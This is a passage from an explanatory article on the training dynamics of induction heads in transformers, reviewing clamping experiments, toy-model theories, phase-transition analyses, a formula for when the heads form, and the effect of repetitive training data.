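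Each model was also trained only once, so luck could have played a part, but later experiments have largely ruled this out for small models. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their training set-ups with three random seeds each (the seed determines the random starting weights, among other things), and the point at which induction heads appeared varied little. One of their models also abruptly got better at recalling B after a second A, slightly after its prefix-matching score rose. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model and found that, during the change, previous-token heads formed first, then induction heads, and then the in-context learning score shifted. This is the order to expect if the completed circuit causes in-context learning to improve. Training divided into similar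 stages with other seeds.

Anthropic's models that shared a dataset were trained on the same texts in the same order, so an unusual stretch of data could in principle have set off the change in all of them at once. That is unlikely, because the models trained only on books went through the same phase change. In a comment printed with the paper, Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, reported likely induction heads in the publicly available models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, but finding them in finished models doesn't show when they formed.

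The shared set-up also weakens the evidence. Aoyama and colleagues found that the timing of the change depends on the amount of text per training step and the length of the context, with no detectable effect of model size. The small and full-scale models both used contexts of 8,192 tokens and, at least early on, about a million tokens per step, so we would expect them to change at about the same time whatever their size. The similar timing across 34 models is therefore much weaker evidence than 34 independent confirmations would be.

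The doubling intervals are a more serious problem for the full-scale models, which have one checkpoint at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion (later for the two largest, which had switched to bigger steps). The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore contains at most one checkpoint of each full-scale model, compared with about fifty of each small one. If the heads had formed a billion tokens before the score rose, the two changes could still look simultaneous. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, 2024) gives some indirect support from models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, in which abilities and the components behind them emerged at similar token counts across sizes, but it doesn't show what happened between two checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model.

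The alternative that Olsson and colleagues take most seriously is that the phase change may be when a model first learns to make its layers work together. Induction heads would then appear alongside other heads that build on the output of earlier ones, and those other heads might account for much of the improvement. The one-layer smeared-key model is evidence against the simplest version of this idea. It has only one attention layer, so no head can build on another, yet it still acquired in-context learning once its keys included the preceding token.

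A large model, unlike a small one, has hundreds of heads, enough to form combinations that a small model has too few heads for. Its curves look much like those of the small models, and a change of mechanism at some size might be expected to show up in them. But this similarity is weak evidence, because the near-constant score could stay the same while its causes changed. To decide between the two accounts, researchers would need to ablate both kinds of head in large models around the time the heads form.

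## Why does the circuit form all at once?

The parts of an induction circuit are of little use without each other. An induction head has nothing to match until a previous-token head writes information for it, and that information contributes nothing to induction until a later head reads it. Finding the right token doesn't help unless the induction head copies it. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would lower the loss, so each part gets a weak training signal while the others are weak. As the parts improve, they strengthen each other's signals, and the circuit forms faster and faster.

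### Three parts that multiply

Suppose a circuit has three parts with strengths a, b and c, and its performance is the product abc, with 1 as the target. If the loss is (1 − abc)²/2, training changes a at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

When b and c are both 0.1, the factor bc is 0.01, so a receives about 1% of the signal it would receive if the other two parts were finished. Three parts that start out equal stay equal. Writing x for their common strength gives

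loss = (1 − x³)²/2 and dx/dt = x²(1 − x³)

(Differentiating this loss directly gives three times the rate, which only changes the unit of time.) The time it takes to get from one strength to another is the integral of 1/(x²(1 − x³)), which splits into 1/x² + x/(1 − x³). The 1/x² term dominates early on, and it is very large when x is small:

| Time | Strength of each part | Performance (the product) |
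|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| 6.7 | 0.3 | 0.027 |
| 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 8.9 | 0.7 | 0.343 |
| 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.729 |

Performance takes about 8.1 time units to rise from 0.001 to 0.125, then about 1.4 more to reach 0.73. Its peak growth rate is about 2,000 times its initial rate. The same equation holds throughout, so nothing external triggers the jump. The parts change before performance visibly does. By time 5.0, each part has doubled in strength, while performance is still below 1%.

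The wait depends heavily on the starting point. If the parts start at 0.05 instead of 0.1, they take about 18.1 time units to reach 0.5 instead of 8.1. If they start at exactly zero, they never move.

The circuit forms sooner if some of its parts are already in place. With one part held at full strength and the other two starting at 0.1, performance reaches 0.73 in about 2.8 time units instead of 9.5, though it still rises slowly at first. With two parts held at full strength, it takes about 1.2 units and there is no slow start, because the last part's rate of change is 1 − a, which is highest at the beginning.

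This calculation illustrates the idea but does not model a real transformer. The parts of a real circuit are matrices rather than single numbers, they don't start out equal, and some may be useful for other purposes before the circuit forms.

### Supplying the parts during training

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did the equivalent experiment on small transformers with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Each training text had two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The model had to give the matching label. The labels were reassigned at random in every text, so memorising them did not help. This is in-context learning in the few-shot sense, but induction solves it by finding the matching image and copying the token that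 follows it.

The models first learned to pick one of the two labels in the text, which is right 50% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among all five labels. Accuracy stayed at that level for a while, then rose to 99.99% as induction heads formed. The trained models also handled image classes and label pairs they had not seen in training.

To separate the parts, Singh and colleagues "clamped" them. At every step of training, they replaced one part's activity with what a perfect version would produce and let the rest of the model learn as usual. They couldn't just install finished weights, because models with different random starting weights store the same information in different directions of the residual stream. When they installed a finished first layer, the second layer learned much faster if the first had been trained from the same model's starting weights than from different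 ones.

They ran the clamping experiments with a single second-layer head, the strongest one:

| What the experimenters supplied | What the model still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | A plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | A plateau, then a sharper drop over about 75,000 iterations |
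| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | A small plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | A smooth exponential, with no plateau |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the jump comes from three interacting subcircuits, which perform the previous-token step, matching and copying. Earlier work had mostly focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

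The pattern fits the multiplication model well, but the evidence has gaps. None of these runs left only the previous-token step to be learned, so nobody saw whether that step forms smoothly on its own. The clamp on the first layer also kept the current and previous tokens separate, whereas they normally overlap in the residual stream. This separation makes the remaining task somewhat easier and could account for some of the speed-up.

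The experiment also shows a limit of studying checkpoints from ordinary training. Singh and colleagues took such checkpoints, gave each a perfect attention pattern, and measured how well the model copied. By this measure copying appeared suddenly, even though it forms smoothly when the other parts are in place from the start. In the multiplication model too, every part speeds up when the others do. A sudden change in a measured component therefore doesn't show that the component is hard to learn, or that it caused the jump.

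### What delays the jump

Singh and colleagues then varied the data. Adding image classes delayed the jump, and so did adding labels, but for different reasons. When they trained the parts separately, extra classes slowed the learning of matching, and extra labels slowed the learning of copying much more. Neither change affected the other part. This makes sense, because a model with more images to tell apart needs a more precise comparison, and one with more labels needs a more precise copy. Measuring matching and copying together would have hidden the difference, since both changes delay the combination.

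They suggest that a larger vocabulary might make induction heads form later in language models by making copying harder, but they didn't test this on language. A larger vocabulary also fits more text into each context, which could have separate effects.

In these models, the first layer supplied some of the information that the second layer copied, whereas it contributed little in the two-layer language model of Elhage and colleagues. Singh and colleagues removed the output of first-layer heads while keeping the second layer's attention patterns unchanged. Removing the three previous-token heads left accuracy at 99.85%, as expected if those heads only help with matching. Removing the other five lowered it to 34.27%, which shows that those five helped supply the copied information.

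### More heads than the task needs

The full model develops several induction heads, although one would be enough. The strongest head reaches about 98% accuracy on the task when all the other second-layer heads are off. Removing only that head also leaves accuracy at about 98%, because the weaker heads together make up for it. Removing any one of the others has almost no visible effect.

Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time, which can miss redundant heads like these. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend also testing each head with all the others in its layer switched off.

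The extra heads seem to speed up training. Models with only one second-layer head learned the task whichever head it was, but later than the full model. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to form in the full model, which suggests a race between heads that depends on their random starting weights. But a race does not fully explain the order, because the head that formed second in the full model was among the slower ones when trained alone. The first head may have helped it form.

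The connections between the layers are redundant as well. The three previous-token heads each supply one or more of the strongest induction heads, and some induction heads can draw on more than one of them. "The" induction circuit in such a model is really a set of overlapping circuits that do the same job. (Later sections take up whether heads in trained models replace one another.)

### Three numbers out of nineteen

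Mathematical analysis can go further if the model is simple enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* uses a simplified two-layer transformer, which receives a list of N item-label pairs followed by one of the items and must give that item's label. The model merges the query and key matrices, drops the value matrices, and stores each layer's output next to its input instead of adding them. It has 28D² weights, where D is the length of the vectors, which comes to 114,688 when D = 64.

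During training, all of these weights depend on only 19 numbers, whatever the size of the model. The proof uses the symmetry of the data. The items are random vectors with no preferred direction, so rotating all of them gives an equally likely dataset, and the average training signal therefore can't depend on direction. The only matrices that stay the same under every rotation are multiples of the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A block of weights that compares items with items must therefore be a single number times the identity. Blocks that deal with positions can have two such numbers, because each label's position vector is a fixed rearrangement of its item's.

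Only three of the numbers become large, and together they make an induction head:

- α controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it.
- β controls how strongly the final item attends to a label whose preceding item matches.
- γ controls how strongly the model outputs the label it has retrieved.

When the experimenters froze the other 16 numbers at zero, the head formed in nearly the same way and slightly faster, so it doesn't need them to form. The remaining three numbers correspond to the parameters of an earlier model by Reddy (2023), which set the attention scores directly. The newer analysis derives them from the training of weight matrices.

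These three parts always form in the same order, unlike the equal parts in the multiplication model. The output strength γ forms first. Untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context, and that average contains the right label, so outputting a little of it lowers the loss. With N pairs, the right label makes up about 1/N of the average, so γ takes time proportional to N to form.

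Matching comes next. An untrained first layer also returns an average, but each label can attend only to what came before it, so its own item makes up a slightly larger share of its average than of the averages at later labels. This difference gives β a training signal, but the signal is weakened twice and is proportional to 1/N². Once β and γ are in place, α receives a strong signal and grows quickly. The whole head takes time proportional to N² to form, so for long contexts, doubling the number of pairs should roughly quadruple that time.

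Both proofs use a simplified architecture and assume that all weights start at zero and that every training step averages over all possible data. The proof of the timing result also assumes that only the three numbers can change, all the vectors are at right angles to each other, and the last pair is always the one the model needs. Experiments on the simplified model agreed with both results. An ordinary two-layer attention-only transformer trained on a similar task also ended up with weight matrices dominated by single diagonals, one for each step of the circuit.

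### A phase transition in the physicist's sense

Both accounts so far produce a jump from equations that change smoothly. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that part of the circuit forms in a first-order phase transition, an abrupt switch from one state to another, as when water boils.

Their theory covers only the first half of the circuit, the previous-token head. It models a single attention layer that has to output, at each position, the token just before it. The theory calculates which attention pattern is most probable given P training examples, across all possible weights, with small weights treated as more likely. It does not model how the weights change during training. P takes the place of training time, and each value of P corresponds to a separate, fully trained model.

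The uniform pattern, in which a head attends equally to all L positions, competes with the previous-token pattern, in which it attends only to the previous position. The previous-token pattern needs larger weights than the uniform pattern, which needs only small ones, but it fits the data better, and the benefit of a better fit grows with P.

The softmax determines how one pattern gives way to the other. To give one position s more attention than each of the others, a head needs a gap between their scores of

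ln[(1 + (L − 1)s) / (1 − s)]

In the theory, the penalty for a pattern grows as the square of this gap. With L = 25, an s of 0.1 needs a gap of about 1.3, an s of 0.5 needs 3.3, and an s of 0.9 needs 5.4. The penalty for each further increase in attention rises at first and then stays fairly constant over a wide range, while the benefit of each increase keeps growing until attention is concentrated. The benefit can therefore outweigh the penalty when there is a lot of selective attention, but not when there is only a little. The theory has two separate optima, one near uniform attention and one near previous-token attention. Which one is better changes at about 300 examples in the main experiment, and the loss drops abruptly there.

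For comparison, Lavie and colleagues removed the softmax and used the scores themselves as attention weights. A head with zero scores then outputs zero instead of an average over the tokens. As P grows, the model first develops uniform attention through a second-order transition, which has a sharp starting point but no sudden jump. Previous-token attention then develops gradually, without another transition. The softmax model doesn't need the first stage, because zero scores already give uniform attention.

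Models trained with Adam, a standard training algorithm, and models sampled directly from the distribution the theory describes both agreed closely with the theory. Every training run with the softmax ended in the predicted state, but some runs without it got stuck in other states. Of the runs without the softmax, Lavie and colleagues report only those that reached the best solution.

They conclude that with the softmax there is "no precursor signal", so nobody could predict the onset of copying from observable quantities. This conclusion goes further than the theory supports, because the theory compares finished models trained on different amounts of data and doesn't describe what happens inside one model as it switches from one pattern to the other. Their own formula also predicts the number of examples at which the switch occurs, which is roughly proportional to L ln² L for long sequences.

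The theory also simplifies by assuming one head in one layer, trained directly on the copying task, with tokens drawn independently and uniformly, very wide vectors, long sequences and strong regularisation (a strong preference for small weights). Lavie and colleagues name a two-layer model as the natural next step, and say that adding the induction head might change the type of transition. They also point out that a timing result such as the N² law can't distinguish a true phase transition from a gradual change, since either could fit the law.

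### A simpler solution in the way

The jump also depends on what the model is doing beforehand. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) studied this with Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each training sequence was built from two or three distinct symbols and had its own random table of probabilities, so the model had to work out the table from the sequence itself.

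Three strategies are available:

- Uniform: give every symbol the same probability.
- Single-token statistics: count how often each symbol has appeared in the sequence.
- Pair statistics: count how often each symbol has followed the current one.

The best prediction uses pair statistics. If the current symbol i has occurred Nᵢ times before, and symbol j followed it cᵢⱼ times, the probability that j comes next is (cᵢⱼ + 1)/(Nᵢ + k), where k is the number of possible symbols. For example, if there are three symbols and the current one was followed by 0 three times, by 1 once and by 2 never, the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

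An induction head can do nearly the same calculation by attending equally to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. If "Mr" appears several times in a text, each surname gets attention in proportion to how often it followed "Mr". The trained two-layer models had this pattern, with a first layer that attended to the previous token.

The models went through the strategies in order. Their predictions were uniform at first and then quickly approached single-token statistics. After a long plateau, the loss dropped again as the predictions switched to pair statistics. Ten models with different random seeds all went through these stages, though the length of the plateau varied a little. One-layer models never got past single-token statistics, even with many times more training. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, a model with three heads per layer went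 through four stages, with an added stage for triple statistics.

Learning single-token statistics first seems to delay the learning of pair statistics rather than help it. Edelman and colleagues trained models on sequences from tables in which every column adds up to one, as every row must. For two symbols, one such table has rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). All symbols are then equally common in the long run, so counting single tokens is no better than guessing. Models trained on these sequences learned pair statistics much faster, even when the test used ordinary random tables.

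They then trained other models on a mixture in which 25% of the sequences had a next symbol that didn't depend on the current one, so single-token statistics were the right basis for predicting it. These models learned more slowly. The comparison counted only the sequences that both groups had in common, so the slower models had trained on more data in total.

This is good evidence that the simpler solution can delay the better one. But changing the tables affects more than how useful single-token statistics are. The mixture also requires the model to handle two kinds of sequence, which could itself cause a delay. Edelman and colleagues claim only that the simpler solution "may delay" the better one.

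They also analysed a simplified model with two sets of weights. One set determines which symbols match in the second layer, and the other determines how far back the first layer looks. Both start at zero. After one training step, the matching weights have moved towards the right answer, in which each symbol matches itself. The look-back weights haven't moved, because while the second layer treats all symbols alike, it makes no difference which earlier symbol the first layer fetches. In the second step, the look-back weights begin to favour the previous position.

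This explains why the first layer has to learn later, but it doesn't fully explain the delay. According to the same analysis, nearly all the training signal in the first step comes from sequences best predicted from single-token statistics. If every symbol is equally common, the main term of that signal vanishes. By this calculation alone, the sequences that slowed learning in the experiment should have helped start it.

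In an earlier version of the paper, Edelman and colleagues suggest another mechanism. They argue that while the second layer's attention is still nearly uniform, training pushes the first layer to attend to the current token instead of the previous one. Together, the two layers then produce exactly single-token statistics. They suspect something similar happens in full transformers.

The simplified model in the earlier version also predicts that the first layer temporarily favours all odd distances (one, three or five tokens back), even though only a distance of one is useful. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern among the nearest positions in their two-layer transformers, shortly before the loss dropped.

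### How the accounts compare

In all of these accounts, a model reaches an easy solution first and a better one late. The easy solution is a choice between two labels in one experiment, an average of the context in others, and single-token counts in another. The accounts differ on what delays the better solution. Singh and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to the weak training signal that each part of the circuit gets while the others are unfinished. Edelman and colleagues add interference from the easy solution, and Lavie and colleagues add that a little selective attention does more harm than good. A real model could have all of these problems at once.

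Few of the predictions have been tested on language models:

| Prediction | Source | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the previous token makes the change come earlier | Singh and colleagues | Supported by the smeared-key experiment of Olsson and colleagues |
| More tokens to copy make it come later | Singh and colleagues | Not tested in the paper |
| Timing depends on context length and not on model size | *On the Emergence of Induction Heads* | Broadly supported by Aoyama and colleagues, but not the N² law |
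| The softmax makes the change abrupt | Lavie and colleagues | Not tested in the paper |
| A simpler solution delays the change | Edelman and colleagues | Not tested in the paper |

The smeared-key experiment is the closest thing to clamping in a language model, because the altered keys provide much of the information about the previous token that the previous-token head would otherwise supply. The multiplication model predicts the experiment's result, but so would any theory in which the previous-token step takes time to learn.

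Like Aoyama and colleagues' results, the analysis of item-label lists indicates that context length affects when the circuit forms and model size doesn't. But in that analysis, context length is N, the number of pairs, one of which always contains the answer, while a longer stretch of ordinary text may contain more repetitions to learn from. Aoyama and colleagues also report that the frequency and reliability of repeated token pairs strongly affect formation. This fits the general explanation, since rare or unreliable repetition would weaken the signal to every part of the circuit.

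Studies differ on which part of the circuit forms first, but their results may be compatible because they measure different things. The toy analyses track weights, and in them the second layer learns to match before the first layer learns to attend to the previous token. Hoogland and colleagues identified heads by where they attend, and in the small language model they trained, previous-token heads appeared before induction heads. A second layer with the right matching weights still can't attend to the right token until the first layer gives each position information about the token before it, so its heads would not yet be identified as induction heads.

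The difference could also be real. In ordinary text, knowing the previous token probably helps to predict the next one even without induction, because a pair of words narrows down what follows better than one word does. A previous-token head would then receive a training signal before any induction head existed. Neither toy task has this benefit. In the Markov chains, the next symbol depends only on the current one, and in the item-label task, the model can predict an item's label only from the pairs in the context. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could clamp a previous-token head from the start of training on ordinary text and see how much of the wait remains.

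## How sudden is the change, and can it be predicted?

Training changes a model's weights a little at each step. In the small models of Olsson and colleagues, the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens lasted about 2,400 steps, a quarter of the training run. In their large models, the window came perhaps 1 or 2% of the way through training. The change is sudden in the sense that some quantity changed much faster during the window than before or after it. A head's score or the model's predictions could change this way even if the weights did not.

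### Could the measurement create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing metrics. They were writing about abilities that appear as models get larger, but the argument applies equally well to training. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and the chance of getting each one right rises steadily:

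| Chance of getting each token right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

A plot of the second row alone would show an ability appearing from almost nothing. If the jump in induction were an artefact of this kind, it should disappear under a finer measure.

Aoyama and colleagues followed four measures through the training of a model with 125 million parameters. For individual heads, they tracked the prefix-matching score and how much a head's output raises the logit of the right token relative to other tokens. For the whole model on repeated random text, they tracked accuracy and the average rank of the right token among all 50,257 in the vocabulary. All four changed abruptly at about the same time, even though only accuracy is all-or-nothing. Accuracy rose slightly later than the rest because the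 right token can climb from last place to second without changing it.

Accuracy can also fail to show a jump that did happen. Judging by accuracy, a model trained on 512 sequences at a time seemed never to learn to complete repeated pairs, but the average rank of the right token improved abruptly. Like average rank, the in-context learning score isn't all-or-nothing, because it is a difference between two losses.

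A continuous measure can still exaggerate how sudden a change is. The prefix-matching score averages attention weights, which are the output of a softmax. Suppose a head chooses among 75 positions, and its pre-softmax score for the matching one is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 higher than for the others. The match then gets 1%, 9%, 42%, 84% or 98% of the attention. If the pre-softmax score grows steadily, attention therefore rises slowly at first and then steeply. In the multiplication model, too, the parts grow well before performance improves. The jump in attention and in predictions is real, but the model's weights may have grown much more gradually.

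### A formula for the onset

To predict when induction heads form, Aoyama and colleagues first had to define when formation begins. They took the highest prefix-matching score of any head at each checkpoint and fitted three straight lines to the curve, one each for the flat start, the rise and the plateau. The onset is the point where the first two lines meet.

They then looked for a relationship between the onset and the training settings of 35 models. They had trained 29 of these themselves, with 50, 125 or 350 million parameters. The other six came from Pythia, a public family of models with unusually early checkpoints, and ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If B is the number of sequences in each batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence, the number of training steps before the onset is

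U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Each step uses B × C tokens, so the number of tokens is

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. With B = 16 and C = 128, the two powers are about 5.7 and 6.3, so N is about 21 million tokens, or 10,000 steps. With Pythia's settings, B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, they are about 79 and 18, so N is about 0.8 billion tokens, or 390 steps. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context size reduces steps by 35% and increases tokens by 30%. A statement that induction heads form "after a billion tokens" is therefore not very informative without the batch and context sizes.

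The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts contain the factor B × C, which varied from about 500 to 2 million. Predicting the number of steps is harder. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and tested it on the rest, it explained 77% to 93% of the variation in the onset, depending on which models they held out.

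For the six set-ups that they repeated with other random seeds, the paper lists the average onsets as logarithms of the number of steps. Converted back, they compare with the formula like this:

| Sequences per batch | Context | Tokens, formula | Tokens, observed | Steps, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16 million | 21 million | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 27 million | 28 million | 6,700 |
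| 16 | 1,024 | 46 million | 53 million | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 60 million | 94 million | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 170 million | 127 million | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 407 million | 426 million | 810 |

The formula gets the order right across a twentyfold range and is never off by more than about 60%, but its errors follow a pattern. Increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens saved only about 11% of the steps instead of the predicted 35%, and increasing the batch from 128 sequences to 512 saved 16% instead of 40%. The savings seem to run out for long contexts and large batches, though the checkpoints of the two large-batch models were too far apart to date the onset precisely.

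Model size had no significant effect. The estimated exponent for size is −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.125. That rules out a large effect, but a model ten times the size could still form induction heads after about a quarter fewer steps, or a third more. All the models above 350 million parameters are Pythia models with the same batch and context size, so nobody has checked how those settings affect the onset in larger models. Aoyama and colleagues say that the law holds over more than three orders of magnitude in size, but the range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters is only a factor of 140.

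An earlier onset doesn't always produce a better model. With a fixed budget of a billion tokens and a context of 1,024 tokens, larger batches kept reducing the number of steps before the onset, but the final loss improved only up to 64 sequences per batch and then got worse.

### The 2022 models formed their heads later

Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about a million tokens per step with a context of 8,192 tokens, which implies 128 sequences per batch. For these settings, the formula gives about 0.4 billion tokens. The observed window began at either 1 or 2.5 billion tokens, depending on which of the paper's two ranges is right, so the formula's estimate is too early by a factor of three to seven.

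Part of the gap may come from different definitions of the onset. Aoyama and colleagues date the onset to when the best head's score starts to rise. The 2022 window is based on the in-context learning score, which should start to change only once the heads are doing something useful.

The same disagreement arises over Pythia, where the formula gives 0.8 billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, put the change at about 2 billion tokens, the first checkpoint where the prefix-matching score passed a threshold. The previous checkpoint was at about 1 billion, so the score could have passed the threshold anywhere between the two. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, treat steps 1,400 to 1,500 (about 3 billion tokens) as part of the period when the heads emerge. If the start of the rise and its steepest part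 are this far apart in Pythia, they could be just as far apart in the 2022 models.

Another possible reason is that a context of 8,192 is four times the longest one used to fit the formula. Aoyama and colleagues trained a further series with 128 sequences per batch and contexts of up to 4,096, and the onset seemed to come later at the longest contexts. They suggest that a longer context helps by putting more tokens into each step and containing more repetition, but hurts by giving the head more wrong positions to attend to. The benefits level off, and the harm may then outweigh them. They point to experiments on a recall task in which longer contexts delayed learning, but they aren't sure that this explains their own result.

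With 128 sequences per step and a context of 1,024 tokens, the heads started to form after about 970 steps. If increasing the context to 8,192 tokens did not reduce the number of steps, the 2022 models would have needed about 970 steps of about a million tokens each. This rough calculation puts the onset at about 1 billion tokens, the bottom of the lower of the two reported ranges.

The learning rate could also explain the delay, since it was still rising at this point in the 2022 models. If it rose linearly, it would have been at about a quarter of its peak at 0.4 billion tokens. In Aoyama and colleagues' models, it peaked after 10 million tokens, or 1% of training. The 2022 models also used a different mixture of text and encoded position differently. Any of these differences could have delayed the heads. To find out which ones did, researchers would have to retrain one of the 2022 models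 several times, changing one setting at a time.

### What the training text has to contain

Induction heads help only if text repeats itself. Aoyama and colleagues describe repetition with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 4/10. Of those four, A and E are followed by the same tokens as before, B is followed by E instead of C, and F ends the sequence, so the reliability is 2/4.

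They generated text with chosen values of both numbers, using the statistics of real web text to decide which token tends to follow which. They then trained 60 models, one for each combination, with a context of 64 tokens. A fairly sharp boundary separated the models that formed induction heads from those that did not. In the curve they fitted to the results, the best head reaches a prefix-matching score of one half when

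reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If 1% of tokens are repeats, about 89% of those repeats have to be reliable. If 10% of tokens are repeats, about 37% have to be reliable, and if 50% are repeats, about 20% do.

Frequency and reliability have different effects. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produced induction heads, but a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1 did not, even though the text contains the same number of repeated pairs in both cases. That makes sense because at a reliability of 0.1, a head that copies whatever followed last time is wrong nine times out of ten.

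The fitted boundary doesn't hold for real text. In the web text used for the main experiments, cut into chunks of 64 tokens, about 17% of tokens are repeats and only 7% of those are reliable. The boundary would require about 30% of the repeats to be reliable, yet models trained on this text with a context of 64 did form induction heads. This is probably because real repetition is uneven. A surname may be followed by the same token nearly every time it recurs, while "the" rarely is, and a head can learn from the surname. The generated text applied the same rates to every token, and Aoyama and colleagues say it's an open question whether that imitates language sensibly. The experiment shows that the repeat rate and reliability both matter, and that reliability matters more, but its thresholds shouldn't be applied to ordinary training data.

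Repetition also affects how steeply the heads' scores rise. When Aoyama and colleagues shortened the context, the rise started after more steps and was flatter. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no head did better than chance. A shorter context means both fewer tokens per step and less repetition, so they separated the two. They kept the batch and context size fixed and selected chunks of real text so that a chosen share of them contained a repeated pair. Less repetition made the rise flatter but had no significant effect on when it began. When only 30% of the chunks had a repeated pair, the heads didn't form at all. The delay therefore seems to come from having fewer tokens per step, and the flatter rise from having fewer repetitions to learn from. (With so few models, a modest effect of repetition on the onset could easily have gone undetected.)

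More than 95% of the web-text chunks of 16 tokens or fewer contained no repeated pair, which explains the flat lines. This also fits Tom Lieberum's comment on the 2022 paper. He found that models easily learned induction on artificial data with a context of only four tokens, and he suspected that the minimum length depends on the data, not the model.

Repetition alone may not be enough to produce induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues also generated text from nine artificial distributions. In three of them, the next token did not depend on the current one, apart from the repetitions they imposed. No head reached a high prefix-matching score on those three, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Still, some heads raised the logit of the right token, and the models learned to complete some of the pairs. Aoyama and colleagues can't explain this and suggest there may be another mechanism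 for induction. If so, a researcher who watched only the prefix-matching score would miss it.

### Which examples build the circuit

If the heads form within a short window, one might suspect that something special in the training data at that moment sets them off. Chen and colleagues looked for it by estimating how much each training example contributed to a given head. Their tool is the influence function:

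influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here f measures how well the head performs induction, and ∇f is the direction in which moving the head's weights would increase f. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on training example z, and a training step moves the weights the opposite way. H describes the curvature of the loss, so H⁻¹ accounts for some weights being easier to move than others. The influence is positive if more training on z would improve the head. Finding the exact curvature would take far too much computation, so Chen and colleagues approximated it and considered only that head's weights.

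They applied this to four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many of these were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, code, database entries and strings of nonsense. Examples that mattered for one induction head tended to matter for other induction heads, but much less for other kinds of head.

An influence score is only an estimate, so Chen and colleagues retrained the models with altered data. Ignoring the most influential examples (at most 10% of the total) made the heads form later or more weakly, and duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random examples made almost no difference. The in-context learning score changed along with the heads, though the repetitive text could also have taught the models other ways of using context. In the end, the heads reached similar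 scores with or without the influential examples.

The influential examples were spread evenly over time. In the smallest model, Chen and colleagues replaced the ones from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential examples from earlier or later in training, which worked about equally well. The induction score also kept rising when they excluded a random 95% of the examples in that window from training. So the jump doesn't depend on a sudden supply of unusual data. Chen and colleagues write that influence is uniform across "the entire training trajectory", but they computed it only in a period around the jump, so the claim holds only for that period.

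Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads develop by steady accumulation until the number of training tokens reaches a critical threshold. The multiplication model explains the same facts without a separate threshold, since it produces a jump even when the data stay the same throughout. The result with 95% of the examples missing is also less surprising given the timing formula. Ignoring 95% of a batch is roughly like training with a batch one twentieth the size, which by the formula would take about three times as many steps, not twenty.

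Because structure seemed to matter more than content, Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential examples for the 14-million-parameter model and write programs to generate text with those patterns. Adding this text during the window raised the induction score at the window's end by between 10% and 16% in all four models. In the largest model, the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558, compared with 0.521 when the patterns came from that model's own influential examples. A small model can therefore be used to find data that speeds up the circuit's formation in a model ten times its size.

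### Reweighting the data from the start

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) start with a structure they want in the model and work out which training data would produce it. They test this approach on Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer attention-only model, which has 3 million parameters and eight heads per layer.

They begin by measuring how much "slack" each head has, meaning how far its weights can vary without much effect on the loss. They then estimate how that slack would change if training put slightly more weight on a particular token in a particular context. They call this response the susceptibility. If χ is the table of susceptibilities, dh a small change in the data, and dμ the resulting change in the heads, then

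dμ = χ dh

Inverting χ (approximately, because it isn't a square table) gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in the heads. Earlier work had found that one of the main patterns in χ links repeated pairs of tokens in the text to the induction circuit in the weights. Wang and Murfet used that pattern to pick out tokens in the training text and multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models with each multiplier.

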